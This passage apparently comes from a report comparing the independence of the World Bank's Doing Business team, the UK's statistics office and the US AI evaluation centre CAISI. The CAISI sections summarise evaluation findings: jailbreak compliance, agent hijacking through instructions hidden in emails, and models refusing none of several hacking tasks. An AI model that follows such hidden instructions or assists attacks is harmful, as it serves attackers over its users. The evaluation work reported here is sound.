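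Instead, the managers worked with Simeon Djankov, a founder of the ranking who was then advising Georgieva, to find changes that would affect only China. They looked for data points that were open to "reasonable question" and that they could change with the "least damage" to the rest of the report. They changed three, one each in starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, and China returned to 78th. Djankov praised the work and wrote that publication should go ahead.

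The credit change concerned a Chinese law on loans backed by collateral. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, and the team at first withheld some of the available points but later gave China more points. No other country had the same law, so no other country's score changed.

China needed only a small increase because its competitors were so close:

| Economy | Published score | Published rank |
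|---|---|---|
| China | 65.29 | 78 |
| Panama | 65.27 | 79 |
| Kenya | 65.15 | 80 |
| Botswana | 64.94 | 81 |
| South Africa | 64.89 | 82 |
| Qatar | 64.86 | 83 |
| Malta | 64.72 | 84 |
| Zambia | 64.50 | 85 |

The Bank later corrected China's score to 64.5, according to Scroll.in's *Ease of doing business*. The three changes had therefore added about 0.8 points out of 100, enough to move China past all seven countries.

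Two changes alone could have raised China from 85th to 78th. The credit topic awarded up to 12 points for legal rights and up to 8 for credit information, so one extra legal point raised the topic's score by 5 and the overall score by 0.5. That would have taken China from 64.5 to about 65.0, and to 80th place. If the team had also accepted an estimate of the time it took to start a company that was two weeks shorter, China would have gained another 0.35 points and ranked 78th, because time was one of four equally weighted measures in its topic.

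The other seven countries presumably had debatable inputs too. If the team had also settled every doubt about Zambia in its favour, Zambia might have stayed ahead. The team could fairly have said that all eight countries were practically tied. The managers could defend each change to China's data individually, but they had looked for doubtful points in only China's data and kept the ones that raised its score.

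### Saudi Arabia, Jordan and Azerbaijan

The 2020 edition, published in October 2019, also listed the countries that had improved most. A draft put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, who by then ran the research department, told the team to find a way to remove Jordan from first place. He argued that the report would not be credible with a country under such economic and social pressure at the top. An employee went to Jordan and confirmed its data were correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. They added a point for the treatment of debts and reduced the estimated time firms needed to comply with a new value added tax. The World Bank's *Most improved in Doing Business 2020*, as published, lists Saudi Arabia first and Jordan second.

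Djankov told the investigators that two senior officials in the Bank's Middle East department had prompted the change, but both denied it. Machen and colleagues point out that Saudi Arabia was buying a lot of advice from the Bank. In January 2019, Djankov had given a speech there predicting that this advice would improve the country's results. A body that sells advice to governments and also rates them has a reason to find that its advice worked.

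Azerbaijan's score, by contrast, went down. Djankov suspected its government of influencing the private experts who answered the questionnaires. The team confirmed most of the reforms, but he ordered the team to leave out three. He also brought forward a change of method after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. Azerbaijan ranked 34th instead of 28th and dropped off the list of top improvers.

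Djankov had some reason to suspect coaching, since a government that wants a better rank may well coach the experts. The Bank's managers later called the new method technically sound, and Djankov admitted that he may have introduced it too quickly. But he already knew who would lose from the timing when he chose it. He could have addressed his concern about coaching by applying the same checks to every country.

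### Why the Bank's controls failed

The World Bank's internal auditors examined the controls on Doing Business data in *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020). Three reviewers were supposed to approve every data point, but the software did not enforce this. Across three editions, staff made 112 changes after circulating the draft within the Bank. Nine lacked a properly documented reason, and these were the same nine irregularities that employees later reported. Five of the nine had passed all three reviews. Additional reviews add little if all the reviewers report to the same manager and that manager wants the change.

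The auditors interviewed 15 of the roughly 60 people on the team. Nine said they had felt pressure to manipulate data, and eight of them said they had done so. Employees told WilmerHale that they could not challenge an order from the Bank's top management without risking their jobs, and some would have had to leave the United States if the Bank had not renewed their contracts. Djankov had told the team at a meeting that he had connections in the ethics office and would find out who complained about him. The eight reported the changes in June 2020, two months after Djankov left.

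Some of the rules existed only as custom. Staff believed, for example, that the Bank never applied a new method in the same edition that announced it, but nobody could produce a written rule. The president's office also saw China's rank 20 days before publication. WilmerHale recommended keeping the ranks inside the team until the report was final, which would have left no time for the October 2017 meetings.

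### Denials, and the IMF's decision

Georgieva, who had become managing director of the IMF in October 2019, said in a statement published by the IMF (2021) that she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role. She denied asking Djankov to get involved. Djankov denied any part in revising the 2018 edition and said he had mostly been in London, but the Bank's access records placed him in its Washington offices. Kim suggested that his aides might have mistaken his wish to be informed for an instruction, and the investigators found no proof that he had ordered improper changes.

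The evidence that Georgieva wanted a better rank for China is strong. She asked for a simulation of the two-city method and later thanked the senior director for doing his "bit for multilateralism". The weekend before publication, she collected a copy of the report from a manager's home and thanked the manager for helping to "resolve the problem". It is less clear whether she knew that the staff thought the final changes were improper, because the senior director had told her in writing that he could "live with" what he called a "technical solution".

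The IMF's executive board met eight times on the matter, according to MercoPress' *IMF Board reaffirms full confidence in Managing Director Georgieva Kristalina* (2021). On 11 October 2021 it expressed full confidence in Managing Director Kristalina Georgieva. It said its review "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role (Kurtenbach, 2021), which is weaker than saying she did nothing wrong. The same day, US Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen called her to discuss the "serious issues" that the investigation had raised, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen’s Call with IMF Managing Director* (2021).

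The board's decision did not affect the corrected rankings, which the Bank had published in December 2020. WilmerHale did not recheck the data or accuse any government official of misconduct. The firm wrote that governments often took a legitimate interest in their ranks. Chinese officials complained about theirs, and the Bank's own leaders, who needed China's support, pressed staff to improve it.

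### Business Ready

The World Bank (2021) ended Doing Business on 16 September 2021, the day after WilmerHale submitted its report. Devex reported that an independent panel had already advised the Bank to drop the ranking, in about 2013, and that the Bank refused. Paul Romer, who was responsible for the 2017 edition, writes in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that he had also raised concerns about how easily someone inside the Bank could manipulate the ranks.

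The Bank published the first edition of the successor, Business Ready, in October 2024. According to the project's website, it has also published a manual on the procedures and safeguards for producing the data, and a separate handbook on how it measures each topic. The *General Methodology* promises clear approval procedures, detailed public data and scores that others can replicate. Business Ready still consults experts about the law, but it also surveys firms about what happens in practice, and a government would find it harder to coach a large sample of firms than a few lawyers.

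Replicable scores alone would not have exposed the China changes. The managers had altered only the inputs, so anyone who repeated the calculation with the published inputs would also have got 78th place. To detect the changes, an outsider would have needed a record of each late change, the reason for it and the name of the person who requested it. In December 2020 the research department's managers promised to keep such a record, and to circulate late changes within the Bank again at least two weeks before publication.

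The managers also promised a manual with rules for the team's dealings with public officials and private experts, and ways to shield staff from pressure. Such rules can make contact with governments orderly and visible, but they should not ban it, because a government must be able to point out that the Bank has misread its law. The rules also don't change who owns the Bank, so its leaders will still need money from the governments it rates the next time they want to raise capital.

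### The same pressure on AI evaluators

An AI developer is in a position similar to China's in 2017. It supplies the model and much of the information about it, it benefits from a good result, and the evaluators will want its cooperation again. In some ways it has more leverage than China had. The Bank could read China's laws without permission, while a developer may control access to an unreleased model and ask for redactions. The Bank also rated 190 economies, but only a few companies build the most advanced models, so an evaluator that loses access to one company can no longer test many of them. The evaluator's own government may also want a good result, such as when the evaluator compares domestic models with Chinese ones.

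The developer may not need to threaten anyone to get a better result. Suppose evaluators try 100 times to get past a model's safeguards and record 20 successes. The developer disputes eight of them, and the evaluators agree that five gave no real help to an attacker. The success rate falls from 20% to 15%. All five decisions may be correct, but nobody has checked whether any of the 80 recorded failures gave an attacker real help. To avoid the Bank's mistake, the evaluators would have to review all 100 attempts by the same standard, and do the same for every other model in the comparison.

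## United Kingdom: ending ministers' early access, and a failure of quality

British law gives statisticians more independence from politicians than the World Bank gave its ranking team from its own leaders. In 2017 the head of the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which produces Britain's inflation, growth and jobs figures, used that independence to stop ministers from seeing the figures a day early. Six years later ONS had to suspend its unemployment estimates because too few people were answering its survey. An official review blamed this failure on the office's own decisions.

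### An authority that answers to Parliament

The 2007 statistics act placed ONS under the board of the UK Statistics Authority, which belongs to no minister's department and also reports to the Scottish and Welsh parliaments and the Northern Ireland Assembly. AISI is part of a ministry. The board's two senior executives are the National Statistician, who leads the profession across government and until 2025 also ran ONS, and the Director General for Regulation, who runs the Office for Statistics Regulation. That office checks the figures of ONS and every other department against the Code of Practice, and reports to legislators in public. *OSR State of the Statistical System Report* (Humpherson, 2026) is a letter to the chair of the House of Commons committee that oversees the Authority, and presents that year's findings on progress and risks. ONS and its regulator are not fully separate,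 because they share a board.

The Authority cannot fine or dismiss a minister who misuses a figure, but it can write to the minister and publish the letter. In September 2017 its chair, Sir David Norgrove, wrote to Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary. Johnson had claimed in a newspaper article that Britain would take back control of about £350 million a week by leaving the European Union. Norgrove called this "a clear misuse of official statistics". Johnson had not subtracted the rebate on Britain's contribution or the money the EU spent in Britain on farming and research.

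Johnson accused Norgrove of distorting the article, and a few months later said that the figure had been too low. The letter did not change Johnson's behaviour, but journalists and opponents could quote it as an authoritative judgement. Norgrove suffered no obvious penalty for sending it, and stayed in his post until 2022, although Johnson became prime minister in 2019.

### A day's notice for ministers

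The 2007 act let ministers write the rules on their own early access, which they did in a 2008 order. The order allowed, but did not require, statisticians to show figures to selected ministers and officials up to 24 hours before publication. The statistician responsible had to judge whether the public benefit outweighed the likely damage to trust.

Supporters of early access argued that ministers must be ready to respond. Reporters ask for comment within minutes of a release, and a minister without a briefing may misread the figure or have nothing useful to say. Critics answered that a day is long enough for a figure to leak and for a government to prepare a favourable account of it. A minister who learned on Tuesday morning that unemployment had risen could find a region where it had fallen and schedule a popular announcement for Wednesday. Opposition politicians would not see the figures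 until 9:30 on Wednesday. Chu (2017), in *Office for National Statistics ends controversial 24 hour 'pre-release' of data*, reported that experts had long thought early access served no legitimate government purpose.

The lists of recipients had also grown. In 2006, ten or eleven people saw the growth figures early, and by 2015 about 50 did. In spring 2017, 114 people had early access to one month's jobs figures, according to The Conversation's *In a victory against spin ministers lose pre-release access to statistics*, whose author ran the Royal Statistical Society. The society recruited the same number of people to sign a letter of protest to The Times.

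John Pullinger, the National Statistician, first tried to limit early access, and from March 2017 fewer people saw the figures, and for less time. PoliticsHome's *Ministers' early access to official statistics comes to an end* reports that he tightened the list after people had leaked figures or passed them on early. By June he had concluded that the limits were not working. Pullinger (2017), in *Ending pre-release access to official statistics produced by ONS*, announced that routine access would stop on 1 July because the harm to public trust outweighed any benefit. Norgrove (2017), in *Letter from Sir David Norgrove to John Pullinger 15 June 2017*, welcomed the decision the same day and called equal access "a fundamental principle of statistical good practice".

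Pullinger could end early access at ONS without a minister's consent or a new law, but he could not end it at other departments, which continued the practice. The Home Office's *Pre-release access to: Outcomes in England and Wales, 2016/17* (2017) lists the people who received the finished crime figures 24 hours before their publication on 20 July, nearly three weeks after ONS had stopped.

ONS still grants early access in exceptional cases and publishes the details. The Bank of England, for example, has received inflation and jobs figures early when it was about to decide on interest rates. This is easier to defend than briefing a minister early, since the Bank needs the figures for a decision it cannot easily postpone.

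ONS also found a fairer way to prepare politicians for questions. The jobs figures used to come out on Wednesdays, a few hours before the prime minister's weekly question session in Parliament. ONS saw a risk that members on both sides would debate detailed figures before understanding them, so from April 2018 it moved publication to Tuesdays. This gave ministers and everyone else just over a day to prepare.

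### Did anyone trade on the early figures?

The end of early access allowed economists to test whether the figures had been leaking. A trader who knows that retail sales will beat expectations can buy pounds before the announcement, which pushes the price up early. Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022), in *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, looked for such movements in the dollar price of pound futures, which are contracts for later delivery. They studied ten monthly announcements from January 2012 to December 2019. They chose the currency market partly because regulators do not police insider trading there as they do in shares or government bonds.

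Prices should react only to the part of a figure that traders did not expect. For each announcement, the economists therefore calculated:

surprise = (published figure − median forecast) ÷ standard deviation of past surprises

They then estimated how far a one-standard-deviation surprise moved the pound from 90 minutes before the release to five minutes after it, and how much of that movement came before the release. Six of the ten announcements moved the market. The table gives the results for the period before July 2017, in basis points (hundredths of a percent).

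| Announcement | Did officials see it a day early? | Total movement | Movement before release | Share before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail sales | Yes | 22.4 | 10.4 | 46% |
| Consumer prices | Yes | 14.6 | 7.2 | 50% |
| Industrial production | Yes | 11.5 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Economic growth (GDP) | Yes | 6.2 | None detectable | – |
| Private survey of manufacturers | No | 11.1 | None detectable | – |
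| Private survey of builders | No | 4.0 | None detectable | – |

Suppose a trader bought £10 million worth of these contracts 90 minutes before the release of a retail sales figure that beat forecasts by one standard deviation. On average, the trader would have gained about £22,000 by five minutes after the release, including £10,000 before the figure was published.

After July 2017, the early price movement ahead of the four official announcements fell by 94%, and the remainder was too small to distinguish from zero. The announcements' effect on prices at the moment of release grew by 32%. Over the same period, the effect of the two private surveys shrank by 47%, so the market had not simply become more sensitive to British news. Prices also took a few seconds longer to adjust, as one would expect if more of the information was new.

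One puzzle is that most of the early movement came in the last half-hour, although officials had the figures for a whole day. Kurov and colleagues explain this with a model of a trader who buys *t* days before the release:

net benefit = µ(1 − e^(−αt)) − ½ρσ²t

Here µ is the value of the secret, σ is the currency's daily volatility and ρ is the trader's dislike of risk. The trader risks losing money on unrelated news by buying too early, or moving the price and giving the secret away by buying too late. α sets how quickly the cost of moving the price falls as the trader buys earlier. With the economists' values, the best time to buy is 49 minutes before the release. But they chose α to fit price movements already observed, so the calculation shows only that a leak is compatible with late trading.

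A leak is the most likely explanation, although the economists could not see who was trading. Some traders may have had better forecasts or private data, such as satellite images, but it is hard to see why these advantages would have vanished in July 2017. The Brexit referendum of June 2016 did not change the pattern.

The size of the effect is less certain. There were only about 30 releases of each figure after the change, and given the margin of error, the fall could have been as small as about two-thirds. The pound had not moved ahead of the private surveys even before the change, so they cannot show whether such early movements were fading everywhere. The growth figures also fit the theory poorly, because about 50 people saw them early and the pound did not move in advance. Perhaps the figures moved the pound too little to be worth the risk. The study tests only one of the critics' two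 arguments, since currency prices cannot show whether ministers used the day to prepare a favourable account.

Many countries have kept early access. Kurov and colleagues cite a 2020 list that includes Australia, Canada, France, Germany and the United States. Andreas Georgiou, the Greek statistician who was prosecuted, compiled it for an article arguing that early access conflicts with professional ethics.

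### How the Labour Force Survey failed

Britain's unemployment rate comes from the Labour Force Survey, which asks people whether they are working, looking for work or doing neither. By 2023 fewer than one in five of the households that ONS approached were taking part. The number of participating households fell to a low of about 14,000 in Great Britain, and in October ONS suspended the survey's estimates.

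A low response rate matters most when the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose that 75% of adults have a job, and that 60% of workers answer the survey, compared with 61% of everyone else. The survey will estimate employment at 74.7%. If the response rates are 15% and 16% instead, it will estimate employment at 73.8%. The error is four times as large, but the gap between the groups' response rates is still one percentage point. Statisticians can give more weight to groups that answer less often, such as young men, but this does not help if young men with jobs answer less often than young men without them.

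ONS has since tried to measure this error. *Building a clearer picture of the labour market* (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026) describes how ONS researchers linked survey answers to the payroll records that employers send to the tax authority. They then reweighted the survey to match the payroll totals, after allowing for differences in how the two sources define an employee. For the start of 2024, this raised the employment rate by 0.8 percentage points, or roughly a third of a million people. It also suggested that fewer people had left the labour market after the pandemic than the published figures implied. The unemployment rate changed much less, and for 2025 the new weights made little difference to employment. ONS calls this early research and has not revised the official figures.

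The office handled the suspension better than India handled its discarded consumption survey. It announced the problem, published substitute estimates based on payroll and benefit records, and resumed the survey estimates in February 2024, labelled as still in development. But the Bank of England and the Treasury had gone months without a reliable official measure of unemployment.

The causes were partly financial. The Cabinet Office and the Authority asked Sir Robert Devereux, a retired senior civil servant, to review the office, and he interviewed most of its senior staff and met 150 others in groups. In *Independent Review by Sir Robert Devereux KCB, June 2025*, he traces the failure to a year in which ONS underspent its budget. To avoid doing so again in 2022–23, its leaders allowed some teams to exceed their allocations. Those teams overspent by so much that ONS had to make cuts everywhere,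 including in household surveys, which had not been allowed the extra spending. With too few interviewers, ONS dropped the extra households it had added to the Labour Force Survey during the pandemic, and the survey failed almost immediately.

Devereux also found that senior managers had preferred new projects to routine work. The government had set aside £178 million over three years for a service that links data from different departments, but few analysts outside ONS used it. Meanwhile, the teams that produced the main economic figures relied on old software. Staff had reported a weakness in the trade statistics as a risk, but nobody fixed it before it caused an error. The producer price figures were wrong because the code did not match the agreed method, and the old programming language made the mistake harder to spot.

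Some managers had raised the alarm, and others had dismissed them as "lacking in accountability". Devereux found no basis for this accusation and was not surprised that so many experienced leaders had left.

### Independent and wrong

Devereux concluded that most of the well-known problems were "the consequence of ONS's own performance". The rules protected the office from ministers and gave the National Statistician control over methods and publication, but the jobs figures still went wrong without any outside tampering. Staff who foresaw the problems had no comparable protection from their own superiors. An AI evaluator could fail in the same way if it spent its money on impressive new tests and neglected the dull work of checking old ones.

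The people who oversaw ONS already had enough power to act, so its failures don't show that it was too independent. Outsiders may have hesitated to criticise its management for fear of seeming to interfere with its figures, but the Authority's board could examine the office's performance, commission audits and question the regulator, and the head of the Cabinet Office was the National Statistician's line manager. The board depended heavily on what ONS told it, and Devereux thought that stronger intervention might have changed the office's direction sooner. UK Parliament's *ONS on path to improve reputation but must learn from past failures* (2026) reports a harsher verdict from MPs, who found that a "toxic culture" had pervaded the office's senior levels and that both the board and the Cabinet Office had failed to act properly.

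This kind of scrutiny need not threaten independence. Devereux examined budgets, staffing and management, and did not ask for a different unemployment rate. He worked from published terms of reference and gave reasons for his findings, whereas President Trump offered no evidence when he dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

The leadership changed almost completely. Sir Ian Diamond, the National Statistician, retired through ill health in May 2025, while Devereux was still at work. His interim successor, Emma Rourke, left that December, and the chair of the Authority's board also stepped down. Devereux had recommended temporarily splitting Diamond's job, because few people are both distinguished statisticians and experienced at managing a large organisation. Darren Tierney, a civil servant, now runs ONS. André Loranger, previously Canada's chief statistician, became National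 Statistician in November 2026 for a five-year term. The Authority and the independent First Civil Service Commissioner oversaw the recruitment, and the King appointed him on the prime minister's advice, according to the Cabinet Office's *André Loranger appointed as new United Kingdom National Statistician* (2026).

The Authority accepted the MPs' findings on 20 November 2026, and the government largely agreed with them. UK Parliament's *UK Statistics Authority accepts Committee findings in full* (2026) reports that they will reconsider the leadership structure over the coming months. They also promised regular updates on the Transformed Labour Force Survey, the planned online replacement for the Labour Force Survey. The government said it shared the MPs' concerns about how ONS had handled that project.

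More households now answer the existing survey, but if ONS therefore reaches more working people than it did a year ago, employment will seem to rise even if nobody has found a job. In October 2026 the survey showed 314,000 more employees than a year earlier, while payroll records showed 92,000 fewer, according to EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* (2026). ONS said the improvements had probably inflated the survey's estimates of employment growth for a time, and it advises people to use payroll records to judge changes in employment.

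The next month's figures conflicted too. Unemployment fell to 4.6%, but more people claimed unemployment-related benefits and payrolls shrank by 32,000 over three months. Curtis (2026), a Labour MP, points out in *We don’t know how many people are unemployed* that the sources have disagreed in the opposite direction in other months. Curtis complains that ministers are sometimes blamed for rises in unemployment, and sometimes credited with falls, that may not have happened. Errors that help the government in some months and hurt it in others do not look like political manipulation, but they still leave the Bank of England without reliable unemployment figures when it sets interest rates.

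## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 2025–2026

Britain's National Statistician could end ministers' early access to figures without their approval. The director of CAISI, the US government's AI evaluation body, has no comparable power. During 2026 the government replaced one director within days, reportedly ordered the centre to stop publishing some of its results, and had its staff start reporting to the White House.

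### A small office in a large department

The Commerce Department created the centre as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

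CAISI belongs to NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, so its director reports to the head of NIST, who reports to Commerce Secretary Lutnick. No law sets out the centre's duties, though bills in Congress would, and neither federal officials nor AI companies have to act on its findings, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. The department's main mission is to promote economic growth, which may conflict with publishing bad news about American products.

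The centre gets $10 million a year in regular funding. It also has a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years, so it can spend about $15 million this year. The loan explains why press accounts of the budget differ. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, puts it at $10 million a year, and Transformer puts it at about $15 million. One article says AISI, the centre's British counterpart, has about eight times the $10 million figure, and the other says it has almost six times the $15 million figure, which puts the British budget at between $80 million and $90 million.

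The size of CAISI's staff is less clear. Transformer reports only that AISI has more than three times as many people. It also says that many people in Washington rate CAISI's technical talent, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, among the city's best. Christiano used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements that began under Biden, when leading companies promised to share details of their models with the new institute. Chinese developers have signed no such agreements, but many of their best models are "open-weight", meaning anyone can download and run them. CAISI therefore needs permission to test an unreleased American model but not to test most of the leading Chinese models.

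### DeepSeek and the Commerce Secretary

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study Chinese models and publish evaluations of them. On 30 September 2025, CAISI released a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results. The evaluators used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. CAISI had built the private ones with universities and other agencies.

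The clearest result was on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. DeepSeek's most secure model followed such instructions 12 times as often as the leading American models. The release doesn't give the two underlying rates, which could be 1% and 12% or 5% and 60%.

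DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. On software and hacking tasks, the best American model solved over 20% more than DeepSeek's best. According to the release, an American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. Because that model only performed about as well as DeepSeek's best, it was not the American model that scored higher on almost every benchmark, so a buyer could not necessarily get both the higher scores and the lower price.

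The second paragraph of the release, before any of these findings, is a statement by Lutnick. He thanked the President's Action Plan and said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He added that the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested models from one foreign company, so its data could not support a claim about foreign AI in general. Lutnick's department also publishes US growth figures, and Directive 3 would have required him to wait half an hour before commenting on those and to issue his comments separately. Nothing suggests that anyone changed the DeepSeek scores to suit him. But readers who distrust the Secretary now have a reason to distrust the numbers too, although the jailbreak result was strong enough to be convincing without his comments.

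### GLM-5.2

CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026 and published the evaluation on 1 May. Some of the scores reappear in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model released on 16 June by Z.ai, another Chinese company. The assessment also names the American models used for comparison. The table gives the main scores in percent.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic Opus 4.8 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Mythos Preview |
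|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turning known software flaws into attacks | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (partly estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language (private) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing software faults (public) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience: olympiad science problems | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
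| OTIS-AIME 2025: school mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public software benchmark and by 36 on the private one. Benchmark contamination could explain the difference, since the public tasks and their solutions are online, though the two tests also measure different skills. Z.ai had claimed that its model's coding ability was roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on the private test CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Customers could not have run this check themselves because they did not have the private questions, so it was useful for a government to do it.

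CAISI combines benchmark results into a single measure using item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare people who have answered different questions. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A model 400 points above one that solves half the tasks would therefore solve about 91% of them. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That put GLM-5.2 about six months behind American models overall and four months behind in hacking. UK AISI also found it close to Opus 4.6 in separate hacking tests.

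CAISI reported that it downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings, then reproduced two of the company's published scores to check its setup. It used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics questions, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. An evaluator that wanted the Chinese model to look weaker could have left the prompt out and reported the lower scores without falsifying any results.

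The findings on safeguards were mixed. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, and the model refused most openly malicious requests. But it refused none of the ten practical hacking tasks that CAISI gave it without openly malicious framing. These findings are more nuanced than "trailing far behind". The summary page does not quote a minister.

CAISI finished the assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). The report's cover is dated 8 July, but the text gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone edited it after 8 July. The change was probably trivial. If CAISI had published a release calendar, outsiders could at least have told whether a nine-day wait was normal.

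### Kimi K3 and one success in ten

On 23 July, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3, CAISI and UK AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The paper concludes that the model performed "significantly below" the most recent leading models at hacking. The evaluators ran only a few tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model.

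One was ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that Chrome uses to run web pages. In the most severe outcome, the attacker can run any program on the victim's computer. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, a gap too large for chance to plausibly explain.

The other test, "The Last Ones", simulated a company network with about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In earlier testing, the two most reliable models had completed it in six and seven of ten attempts.

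How much do these last counts prove? Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, starts by assuming that two models are equally good. Kimi K3 and the model with six successes had seven between them in twenty attempts. If the models were equally good, those seven successes would fall among the twenty attempts at random, and the test asks how often the split would be at least as uneven as one against six:

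p = 2 × [C(10,0) × C(10,7) + C(10,1) × C(10,6)] ÷ C(20,7) = 2 × (120 + 2,100) ÷ 77,520 ≈ 0.06

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and the factor of 2 is there to include equally uneven splits in the other direction. The same calculation for one success against seven gives about 0.02. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05, so Kimi K3 is significantly worse than one of the two models, while its difference from the other narrowly misses the threshold. Its own success rate is also very uncertain, because one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

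Even these p-values slightly overstate the evidence for the report's conclusion. Four models had completed the attack before, and the comparison uses only the two that did best, whose results may be partly luck. The earlier tests may also have used different settings. The conclusion that Kimi K3 lagged is still well supported, but mainly by ExploitBench.

The joint report doesn't name the American models, so readers can't tell whether the 28.5 steps, the 20 successful attacks and the six and seven completions all came from the same models, and outside researchers can't repeat the comparison. The omission is hard to explain on security grounds, because CAISI had published the names and scores of three American models six days earlier.

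The two July reports also give GLM-5.2 different ExploitBench scores, 21.4% (standard error 0.9 points) in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint one. Different settings could account for this, but the joint report doesn't mention the discrepancy. NIST also updated the Kimi K3 page on 12 August without saying what had changed. A statistical agency with a revision policy would have had to explain both the discrepancy and the update.

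### From April to November

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Collin Burns loses the directorship after four days, and Chris Fall replaces him |
| 1 May | CAISI publishes its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| May | The Commerce Department removes details of testing agreements from its website |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | The press reports an order to CAISI to stop publishing |
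| 17 July | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.2 |
| 20 July | The press reports Fall's resignation |
| 23 July | CAISI and AISI publish their assessment of Kimi K3 |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes an assessment of GLM-5.3 |
| 12 October | The press reports a plan to move three senior officials to the White House |
| 8 November | The Associated Press reports that staff have been asked to report informally to the White House |

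Burns had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Transformer writes that the White House stepped in to remove him, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. A Commerce Department official gave Mitchell a milder account, saying that the department had "decided to move in a different direction" while Burns was still in the hiring process.

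There was a reasonable argument against Burns, since someone who has just left a company may go easy on it or be too hard on its rivals. The department could have addressed this by keeping him out of decisions on Anthropic's models, or by barring all recent employees of AI companies from the job. It did not publicly cite this concern. Fall, his replacement, was qualified, having run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, but the episode showed Burns's successors how quickly they could lose the post.

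Fall left after about three months. The Associated Press calls his departure a resignation. In an August letter to Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, first wrote that Fall had resigned but later asked why the White House "abruptly ousted" him (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also been acting head since Fall left.

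The descriptions that disappeared from the website in May covered agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation and that CAISI continued testing leading models. The deletion did not itself cancel the agreements, but the public can no longer use the website to check what the companies promised or whether the terms have changed.

Executive Order 14409 set up a second testing system by directing the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to create a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of advanced models. The three also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. A letter from Senator Budd's office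 (2026) describes these provisions, and CAISI is not among the three agencies it lists. Tucker (2026) reported in August that many details of the new federal process remained confidential.

### Did publication stop?

*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a reported order covering public reports on what leading AI models can do. The Associated Press made a broader claim in November, writing that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research". That can't be literally true, because the centre published two assessments in July and another in September.

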